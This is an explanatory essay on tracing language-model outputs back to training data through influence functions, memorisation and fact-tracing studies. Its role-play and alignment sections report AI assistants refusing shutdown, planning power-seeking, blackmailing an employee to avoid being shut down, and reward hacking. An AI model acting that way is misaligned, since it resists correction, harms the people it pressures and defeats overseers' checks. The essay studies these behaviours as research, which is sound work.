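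Methods that follow the training run are not necessarily accurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues analysed the errors of such methods. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the true change with the predicted one. Their analysis did not include MAGIC.

One major source of error was assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Most existing unrolling formulas assume simple gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and true changes from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B,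 the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example was used. Errors from rounding and hardware were small. In two small image networks, the formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly if the batch came near the end of training, but much less well if it came early, especially at higher learning rates. If the same holds for pretraining, which takes far more steps than any of these tests, the scores will be least reliable for the texts used earliest.

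## What pretraining data lies behind abstract and role-play answers

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran the first influence scans of large language models, comparing four pretrained Transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In some of their queries, the model completes a sentence from stored knowledge, such as "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index." Others involve solving maths problems, continuing code, translating or playing a role, and many come from conversations with an AI assistant.

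For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues read the highest-scoring texts from an unfiltered scan of at least 10 million pretraining sequences. Much of the evidence about abstraction therefore consists of people's descriptions of short lists of texts. As a check, the researchers hired crowdworkers to summarise the top texts for seven queries and explain how each related to its query. The workers, who did not know where the texts came from, found most of them relevant. This supports the descriptions, but a text can be relevant to a query without having changed the model.

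### From shared words to shared themes

The most influential texts for the smallest model mostly share words with the query, while those for the largest share its theme or method. The table gives one text per model for each of three queries.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down | An article about a coalition government that has "no right to continue existing" | A science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay |
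| Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many in total? | A legal text about whether the clips that secured a lift were safety devices | A worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group of girls |
| A Python function for binary search, with meaningless names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A Java program for binary search |

All of the small model's top 20 texts share short strings of words with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but are at most vaguely related to its meaning. The large model's top texts share few words with the refusal. Besides the scene with Hal and the story of the man in the desert, Grosse and colleagues show an account of chronic illness in which the sufferer's brain, stomach and bowels argue with one another. They found this account in a separate search limited to texts that share words with the query.

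The code query is probably the most informative of the three. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of it. Grosse and colleagues replaced the function and variable names with single letters so that they would not reveal the algorithm. The Java program uses ordinary names and a different programming language but follows the same procedure. It still shares a few keywords with the query, such as "else" and "return".

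The contrast between the models is less sharp than these examples suggest, because Grosse and colleagues picked some of them for display. The calculation about friends ranked second for its query, behind a solution to a trigonometry problem. They chose the Java program, which ranked third, because it was an interesting case. For the small model's maths query, they skipped five texts that just repeated words such as "add". The small model's top 100 texts for binary search also include real code, though less closely related to the query.

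Leaving out texts whose influence came from just a few tokens may also make the large model's lists look more abstract than they are, because the omitted texts probably include those that matter only for repeating a rare word.

The results for a parody query are harder to attribute to selection, because they cover 50 texts per model. In this query, a user tricks the assistant into giving a comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The small model's 50 most influential texts all contain words from the query, such as "Nickelback". The large model's top 50 include political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

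Simple factual queries are an exception to the trend. The top 100 texts for these queries often include the information needed to complete the sentence, whatever the size of the model. For example, the top texts for the inflation query contain the words "Consumer Price Index" for both models.

The scores suggest another reason for the change with scale. Grosse and colleagues give scores for texts from both models on seven queries, and the small model's text always scores higher, by a factor ranging from about 2 for inflation to 27 for the parody. For the parody, the small model's text is a short post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination. Its score of 2.57 means that one more copy would make the whole reply about 13 times as probable. The small model presumably gave the band's name a very low probability, so any text that made the name more familiar helped a great deal. A larger model may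 predict such words fairly well, so texts that help with tone or structure can rank higher. The shift from words to themes could then partly reflect how well each model already predicts the reply. Scoring each model on replies it had written itself would help to separate the two explanations, but all four models were scored on the same replies.

Poor approximation is a less likely explanation for the shared words. On the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top texts from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the queries, while those from gradient similarity, a less accurate method, had no noticeable relationship to them.

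The claim that influence follows surface features fits this study's smallest model much better than its largest. Later work on small models mostly fits the same trend. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", they found that the influential sentences included more related structures as scale increased. They expect less change for constructions that reduce to a fixed pattern, such as sentences that begin with "there is".

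*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examines grammar in a model with 67 million parameters, and warns that the words and structures of the influential sentences might change in larger models. It also cites a 2025 finding that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) likewise holds that data influences models consistently across scale. These findings are compatible with the 2023 results, because a dataset that helps a small model may usually help a large one too, even if the ten highest-scoring texts out of 10 million are completely different for the two models.

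### Influence across languages

Translation gives a cleaner test of abstraction because texts in different languages usually share few words. Grosse and colleagues used two queries, the refusal to be shut down and the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. For each model and query, they took the ten English texts that most influenced the English version, then translated the query into Korean and Turkish and scored the same texts against the translations.

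In the 810-million-parameter model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size and was greatest in the 52-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the larger models store some of what they learn in a form that several languages share.

The translation test is weaker evidence about the small model. Each model had its own ten texts, and the small model's texts for the refusal query matched it mainly through shared English words, so they were bound to lose influence when the query was translated. The water query is a fairer test, because the top texts for simple facts usually state the fact, even for small models. But a small model may be bad at Korean. If it struggles to produce ordinary Korean words, the log-probability of the translated reply depends mostly on spelling and grammar, which English texts can't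 help much with. The growth in influence with model size may therefore reflect better Korean and Turkish as well as more abstract knowledge.

The test also covers only two queries and two languages, so it does not show how general the effect is. It does not compare the English texts with Korean or Turkish ones, which might have far more influence on the translated replies.

### Influence by layer

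To find where in the network influence was located, Grosse and colleagues examined layer scores for the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 randomly selected queries, or 25,000 sets of scores. On average, influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly across the layers.

Individual types of query had more distinctive patterns of influence across the layers. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers, which are closest to the next-token prediction. For mathematics, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. Role-play queries also relied mainly on the middle layers, with some influence in the lower and upper ones. The smallest model's patterns were roughly similar but less consistent.

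Grosse and colleagues then ranked texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the network. For the inflation query, the top texts from the lower and upper thirds both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top text from the middle third was a guide to economic indicators such as the trade deficit, consumer confidence and house prices, and did not contain the phrase.

They did the same for a reply in which the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent "in order to survive and thrive". For the upper third of the network, an influential example was a management text about organisations that need to "survive and thrive" in a changing environment. For the lower third, it was an article about fake "superintelligent video". Only the example for the middle third matches the reply's reasoning. It is an essay about a robot that is told only to fetch coffee and disables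 its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Many earlier studies of influence had used only the final layer to save computation. If the middle layers carry the more abstract connections, those studies would have missed them and made the models look more dependent on shared words than they are. The results by layer, though, cover only the MLP weights and rely on the assumption that the layers are independent. For the rankings by thirds, Grosse and colleagues also considered only the 10,000 texts that had scored highest across the whole network, so they might have missed a text with a strong effect in the middle layers and an opposite effect elsewhere.

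### Role-play and the argument for imitation

Three of the queries come from an early version of the assistant that often behaved like an AI from a cautionary tale. In one, it refused to be shut down. In another, it answered a question about its goals by describing how it would gain power and resources. In the third, a user told it to think like a superintelligent agent pursuing a goal and asked for a plan to make many paperclips. Its plan included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. The paperclips come from a well-known thought experiment about AI risk, in which a powerful machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The assistant often added a disclaimer that such replies were unrealistic or unethical.

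For the largest model, the top texts for the refusal were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living beings, often with a wish to survive. For the other two replies, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many of those for the paperclip query discussed the paperclip thought experiment. The smallest model's top texts again shared words with the queries. One repeated the word "paper" hundreds of times, and another described a Minecraft server where players gather resources and defend themselves.

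Grosse and colleagues considered several ways a model might produce role-play answers. It might stitch together phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. It might simulate an agent in great psychological detail, or plan how best to achieve that agent's aims. Or it might have learned how certain kinds of character tend to behave without understanding why.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* concluded that the model was imitating behaviour at an abstract level. Simple copying was unlikely because the researchers found no sentences nearly identical to the replies, even when they searched specifically for texts with the same words. They also found no influential texts about complex plans, which they would have expected if the replies came from planning.

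*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes this as only weak evidence against planning, because if the model had learned to plan from a very large number of texts, no single one would appear at the top of the list. The paper therefore appeals to simplicity, arguing that imitation is enough to explain the replies, so there is no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

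The concession weakens the argument considerably, and there are two further reasons to doubt that texts about planning would have ranked highly. First, the score measures influence on the log-probability of the whole reply, and most of the information in a reply about paperclip factories is in its subject and wording. Essays on the same subject would therefore score well whether the model had planned its answer or imitated one. Second, influence scores miss learning that requires several parts of the network to change together, which is probably how an ability to plan would develop. The lists are therefore poor evidence of how the model put these replies together, though they are good evidence of where the content came from.

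Because the influential texts change so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues are also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger assistant that gave the replies.

### Changing how much pretraining text describes AI

If assistants imitate the AIs described in their training data, changing those descriptions should change how the assistants behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved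 badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

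| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results for well-behaved AI support the imitation account most strongly, because the effect was large and carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of bad behaviour by only 6 percentage points, and did not raise it at all on the held-back scenarios. Random choice between two options would give 50%, so a rate of 51% may only mean that the model had little or no preference.

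Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points, which fits the idea that ordinary web text makes models somewhat more likely to choose the misaligned action. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we cannot tell which kind of text was responsible. Because of the expense, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between training runs.

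Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models as assistants in the same way, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. When they added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining, however, the increase in misaligned choices lasted through fine-tuning.

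Anthropic has proposed a similar explanation for its own models' behaviour. In one of its tests, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

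A model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Euronews (2026) quotes a firmer statement from Anthropic on X, in which the company blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The experiment shows that stories portraying AI as good can reduce the behaviour, but it does not establish Anthropic's claim, because Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the negative portrayals from pretraining to see whether the behaviour would disappear. They also brought misbehaviour in these tests close to zero with a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas. Because this remedy worked without any fiction, it is harder to infer that fiction caused the behaviour.

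Imitation and planning are also hard to separate in the blackmail tests. Models that chose blackmail often wrote beforehand that being shut down would prevent them from achieving their goal, so they had to stop it, and that the affair gave them leverage. This is a simple plan, but the model may still have learned from fiction that an AI in this position would make it. To imitate a scheming character well enough, a model has to do some of the character's scheming. This fits the persona selection model, a recent theory summarised in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out one of them and refines it into the assistant.

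### How much of the effect survives fine-tuning

The influential texts for the role-play queries included both stories that show an AI acting in a certain way and essays that only describe how one might act. Descriptions alone can change behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, but did not demonstrate it, could make the model do it more or less often.

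Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that demonstrations have a stronger effect than general descriptions. They tested midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning. Their documents described AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages according to a charter of fair rules, without considering the price. They left two of the rules out of the fine-tuning examples to see whether the model would still follow them. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed these two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when they replaced the documents demonstrating the two rules with general descriptions.

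OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, followed up the work by Tice and colleagues. As Baines and colleagues summarise it, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests. In Anthropic's results, by contrast, the benefits of the documents lasted through further training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

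Another experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests how easily fine-tuning can override what a model has learned from documents. They fine-tuned the dispatcher model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price always favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter favoured another. This time the model followed the charter 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

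The 2023 influence scores would not show an effect like this. A small number of fine-tuning examples could have determined whether the assistant refused to be shut down, even if it had learned from science fiction what such a refusal sounds like.

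## Memorised passages, facts and reasoning

If a model copied its replies from a handful of texts, those texts should account for most of the influence on each reply. A short list of the top texts is not enough to test this, because it omits all the lower-ranked texts. In the 2023 scans of its language models, Anthropic therefore also measured how influence varied across the whole sample of pretraining text.

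### How concentrated influence is

For each query, the researchers took the 500 highest scores from a scan of about 5 million texts and compared several standard curves with them. For most queries a power law fitted best. Under a power law, the frequency of a score $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so the share of texts that score above $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

For the assistant's refusal to be shut down, $\alpha$ was 2.28. Texts that score at least twice as high are therefore about 2.4 times rarer, and those that score at least ten times as high are about 19 times rarer. If the scores followed a bell curve, scores that high would be almost impossible.

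Influence was very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it ignores negative scores. If many texts raise or lower the reply's probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but adding up only the positive ones inflates the total. The true share of the top texts may then be higher.

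These shares are still far from what copying would produce, since 1% of 5 million texts is 50,000 texts. Scores declined smoothly from the top, and no single text dominated. The researchers plotted eight queries for the 52-billion-parameter model. No text scored above 1 nat for any of them, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The replies contain far more than 1 nat of information, so the researchers concluded that each drew on a great many texts.

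I would not put much weight on the absence of high scores, though, because the scan covered only a sample of the pretraining data.

A larger sample would probably contain higher scores because the tail is so long. If the power law for the refusal continued to hold, the top score in a sample ten times as large would be about six times as high.

### The quotation test

A finding of no copying could mean only that the method cannot detect it. To rule this out, the researchers chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory, and scanned unfiltered training data for each. For every passage and all four models, the most influential texts contained the exact passage. The most influential text for part of the Gettysburg Address reproduced most of the speech. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, it was a review that quoted the line while discussing another novel.

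The researchers also examined many of the assistant's ordinary replies, this time searching the training texts that shared the most words with each reply. Except in famous quotations and replies to prompts designed to elicit memorised text, they found no copied sentences and no paragraph that followed a training text's ideas step by step.

The top text for the Gettysburg Address quotation scored 0.452, but the top text for the *Anna Karenina* quotation scored only 0.009, even though it contained the whole answer. The model has presumably memorised that line so well that another copy would make little difference. So a reply can be pure quotation even when no text scores above 0.1, which further weakens the argument from low scores. The quotation test worked because the top texts contained the passage, regardless of their scores.

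The test also covers only passages that the models had seen very often. The top 100 texts for these queries all contained near-identical passages, so the sample must have included at least 100 copies of each. If a passage appears only a few times in the corpus, a sample will probably miss it. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have memorised texts in subtler ways that the test could not detect. These might include borrowing a plot or thoroughly rewording an argument.

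### Self-influence and counterfactual memorisation

Another approach starts from a training text and asks how much its presence in the training data improves the model's prediction of that same text. This effect is called self-influence. The direct way to measure it is to train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data and compare those that saw the text with those that did not:

$$\text{mem}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[M(z)\mid z\in S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[M(z)\mid z\notin S\big]$$

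Here $M(z)$ is a model's performance on the text, such as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. Influence functions can estimate a similar quantity without retraining by using one text as both the training text and the query:

$$\frac1N\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^s)$$

This is never negative, because one more copy of a text always pushes the model towards predicting it.

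*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the retraining approach to language models to set aside "common" memorisation, such as general knowledge. Suppose a page states that Paris is the capital of France. Models trained without that page can still complete the sentence, so the difference in accuracy between models trained with and without it is close to zero. If a page contains a phone number that appears nowhere else, only models trained on that page can complete it. If they get 90% of the digits right and the others get 10%, the difference is 0.8.

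The study found memorisation of this kind in all three text collections it examined, and measured how memorised texts affected predictions on other texts. It used small models, and suggested that models with a deeper understanding of language might show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no wording. The 2023 scans later found such influence in Anthropic's largest model.

Self-influence can badly understate memorisation when the data contain near-copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) calculated the influence of every training text on every other in a small language model. Near-duplicates had much lower self-influence but could still be extracted from the model almost word for word. Removing one copy changes little if another remains. The full set of scores does reveal the duplicates, because each copy strongly influences the others.

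A model can generalise well even when some training examples have high self-influence. *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) measured self-influence in a simple language model and warned that high values could indicate overfitting or a threat to privacy. But it also cites Feldman and Zhang (2020), who trained thousands of image classifiers on different subsets of the data and found that examples with high self-influence improved accuracy on new images. One plausible reason is that an unusual training image may be the only one that resembles an unusual test image, so the model has to memorise the training image to recognise the test image.

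### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Facts are a useful intermediate case between memorised passages and reasoning. A model can hardly give the correct opening date of an obscure library unless a training text stated it, but it can express the date in a sentence of its own. If influence functions find the sources of a model's answers, they should find texts that state the fact.

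*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tested this on facts that a model had learned during fine-tuning. It ranked candidate sentences for each fact and scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over all facts. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25, a search for shared words that uses no information about the model, scored 77.6 without any tuning, while the best attribution method scored 67.7 after extensive tuning.

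Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. Earlier tests had usually mixed the correct sentences with only about 300 others, but Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then every passage in C4. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.401 with the small candidate sets to 0.001 with all the Wikipedia sentences.

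They also measured whether the selected texts changed the model's answer. Starting from the finished model, they took a single training step on one text and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the increase over the top ten texts for each fact. The table compares BM25, Gecko (a system that searches by meaning) and their own influence method, TrackStar.

| Texts selected by | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability (points) | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability (points) |
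|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Known to state the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko found texts that stated the fact, but the texts TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer at least twice as much. TrackStar's texts even had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. A text that states a fact can therefore affect the model's answer less than one that doesn't.

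The test of a single training step favours gradient methods, since a text's gradient largely determines what that step does. Even so, a plain product of gradients, without TrackStar's corrections, selected C4 passages that raised the probability by only 0.04 points. The test also concerns only the finished model, as the scores do.

Chang and colleagues examined the content of the influential passages. Many made the answer more likely in general. For example, a passage that repeats "English" many times can raise the probability of "English" as the answer to any question about language. At least 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained some part of the answer's name. Other passages supported a guess. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and simply associated the name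 with Ethiopia. Another passage gave a man's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes it likely that his native language was Dutch.

A well-known fact can have the opposite problem. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, texts that state this may have almost no gradient by the end, so less relevant texts can rank above them. For a query about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage listed a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Some results were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

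TrackStar found more fact-stating texts as the model grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on texts that state the fact. But the gap remained large in the 8-billion-parameter model, which got only 32% of the facts in the original collection right. Sindlinger and colleagues add that neither Chang and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues, who studied reasoning, retrained models on controlled data to check that the influential texts carried the property the model had used.

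### Answers to factual and reasoning questions

Ruis and colleagues compared factual recall with reasoning in two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from tasks the model got right at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points, the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The factual questions were split evenly between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong.

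They scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from every stage of pretraining. The replies came from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the document gradients came from the pretrained versions, so the scores do not measure the effect of the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand. Of the two models studied, the smaller had the answer in these documents for 55% of its factual questions, and the larger for 30%, though its questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A reasoning answer counted even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

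The gap is partly a result of how Ruis and colleagues counted, because a reasoning answer needs several steps to appear and a factual answer needs only one statement. The fact-tracing results also show that influence rankings often miss texts that contain the answer. When Ruis and colleagues searched below the top 500 documents, they found the answer to a step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A post containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked only 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2. Another question had its complete answer spread over two documents, which ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second was among the documents with the most negative influence in the sample.

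The counts for single steps show the same pattern in the smaller model. Of 43 documents containing the answer to a reasoning step, 9 were in the top 0.02% of the ranking, compared with 35 of 73 documents containing the answer to a factual question. The contrast is much less clear in the larger model, where the counts were very small: 4 of 7 for reasoning steps and 15 of 17 for factual questions.

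The top documents often contained methods rather than answers. A practice sheet on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A list of trivia that gave the height of Everest ranked in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions. One of those four asked about the largest ocean, and the list also contained that answer.

The slope questions give the clearest evidence. The slope of a line through $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ is

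$$\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}$$

Ruis and colleagues found documents that showed how to calculate this, in code or in mathematical notation, among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. They included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the formula. The same documents recurred across questions, so the smaller model's top 100 lists included only 18 different ones, and the larger model's only 8.

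### Shared procedure or shared wording

Ruis and colleagues measured how much different questions relied on the same documents by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions.

Questions with similar replies will tend to have correlated scores whatever the reason for the similarity. A document's score is its gradient multiplied by a vector that depends only on the query. If the document gradients vary across directions roughly as the curvature matrix $G$ does, which is plausible in a well-trained model, the covariance of the scores for queries 1 and 2 is approximately proportional to

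$$\nabla\ell_1^{\top}\,G^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_2$$

apart from damping. This is the influence of one reply on the other. A high correlation therefore means that training on one worked slope problem would help with another, but the help could come from the procedure or from the wording.

Wording clearly affects the correlations. In the larger model, two slope replies that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, two replies with the same wording and the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. Two unrelated factual questions had a correlation of 0.63. Both asked for a name or symbol, and both replies were short and put the name or symbol in quotation marks.

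To separate the two explanations, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. One stated that the slope of a line was −22 and then asked for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions. They also counted how many pairs of questions within each task were more highly correlated than any pairing of a question from that task with an unrelated query.

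| Task | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 |

This supports a shared procedure for slopes, but there is weaker support for arithmetic and little for linear equations, where Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations. Even for slopes, the evidence is inconclusive because the control replies lacked the worked steps of the real ones. A better control would keep the layout of a slope calculation but use a different formula.

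### What the sample may have missed

Ruis and colleagues consider an explanation that would reverse their conclusion. The models may rely on documents too rare to appear in the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The top-ranked documents for reasoning would then be relatively unimportant, and a scan of the whole corpus might rank documents containing the answers at the top.

They give three reasons to doubt this. First, the top documents are clearly relevant, and although the sample contained answers to many reasoning steps, those answers did not rank highly. Second, the correlations within each task are highly significant. Third, the control questions did not produce the same results. They also think a model is unlikely to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

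The strongest of these arguments is that some documents containing an answer ranked low, which shows that containing an answer was not enough to make a document influential. Statistical significance adds very little, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.002 is more than four standard errors from zero. The size of the correlations matters far more. The controls rule out superficial similarity as an explanation for some tasks but not for others, as the linear equations show.

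Contrary to expectations, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for factual questions. Among questions the model answered correctly, influence fell with a document's rank $r$ roughly as $r^{-0.36}$ for reasoning and $r^{-0.32}$ for facts. At these rates, the 500th document has about 11% of the top document's influence for reasoning and 14% for facts.

Noise may explain some of this concentration. For the slope question with the steepest decline in influence, the top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse, though Ruis and colleagues point out that noise should affect factual questions too. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. If so, concentration is a poor test of memorisation. Total influence per nat was still usually lower for reasoning questions,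 so their top documents had a larger share of a smaller total.

A less prominent result suggests that the scores for single documents may be very noisy. The two models were trained on the same data and shared 36 questions, but the correlation between their scores for the same question averaged only 0.02. Even when both gave exactly the same reply about the capital of Belgium, it was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlations to the 2023 finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related texts, but it is hard to see why that would apply to a simple question about a capital city.

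### Mathematics and code

Code was prominent among the influential documents for reasoning. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared among the top 50 documents 50 times as often as chance would predict for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger one. Other sources of code were about twice as common as expected.

This does not show that more code would improve reasoning, because code was just as over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the replies, and it was also over-represented for the control questions. Ruis and colleagues leave open which properties of code make it influential, and which kinds of code help or harm.

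In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of mathematics and code, then used EK-FAC to score each example by its effect on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. Examples from the same subject as the answers had the most influence, but many code examples also scored well for mathematics, and many mathematics examples scored well for code. Among mathematics examples, those that used symbols such as $x$ helped code the most.

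They then studied Qwen2.5 models trained on long worked solutions. Hard mathematics and programming problems had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming tasks had the most influence on code. To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, keeping the dataset at 17,000 examples, and fine-tuned again. They also tried the reverse. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), on MATH500 and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

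| Model and fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion, harder maths and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion, easier maths and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14 billion, harder maths and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
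| 14 billion, easier maths and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The change predicted to help, based on the scores, did at least as well as the alternatives on every test. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 10% to 20% means three more problems solved. The opposite change also beat the original data in three of the four AIME comparisons and tied in the other, which the scores do not explain. The programming results fit the prediction more consistently, but the gains over the original data were small.

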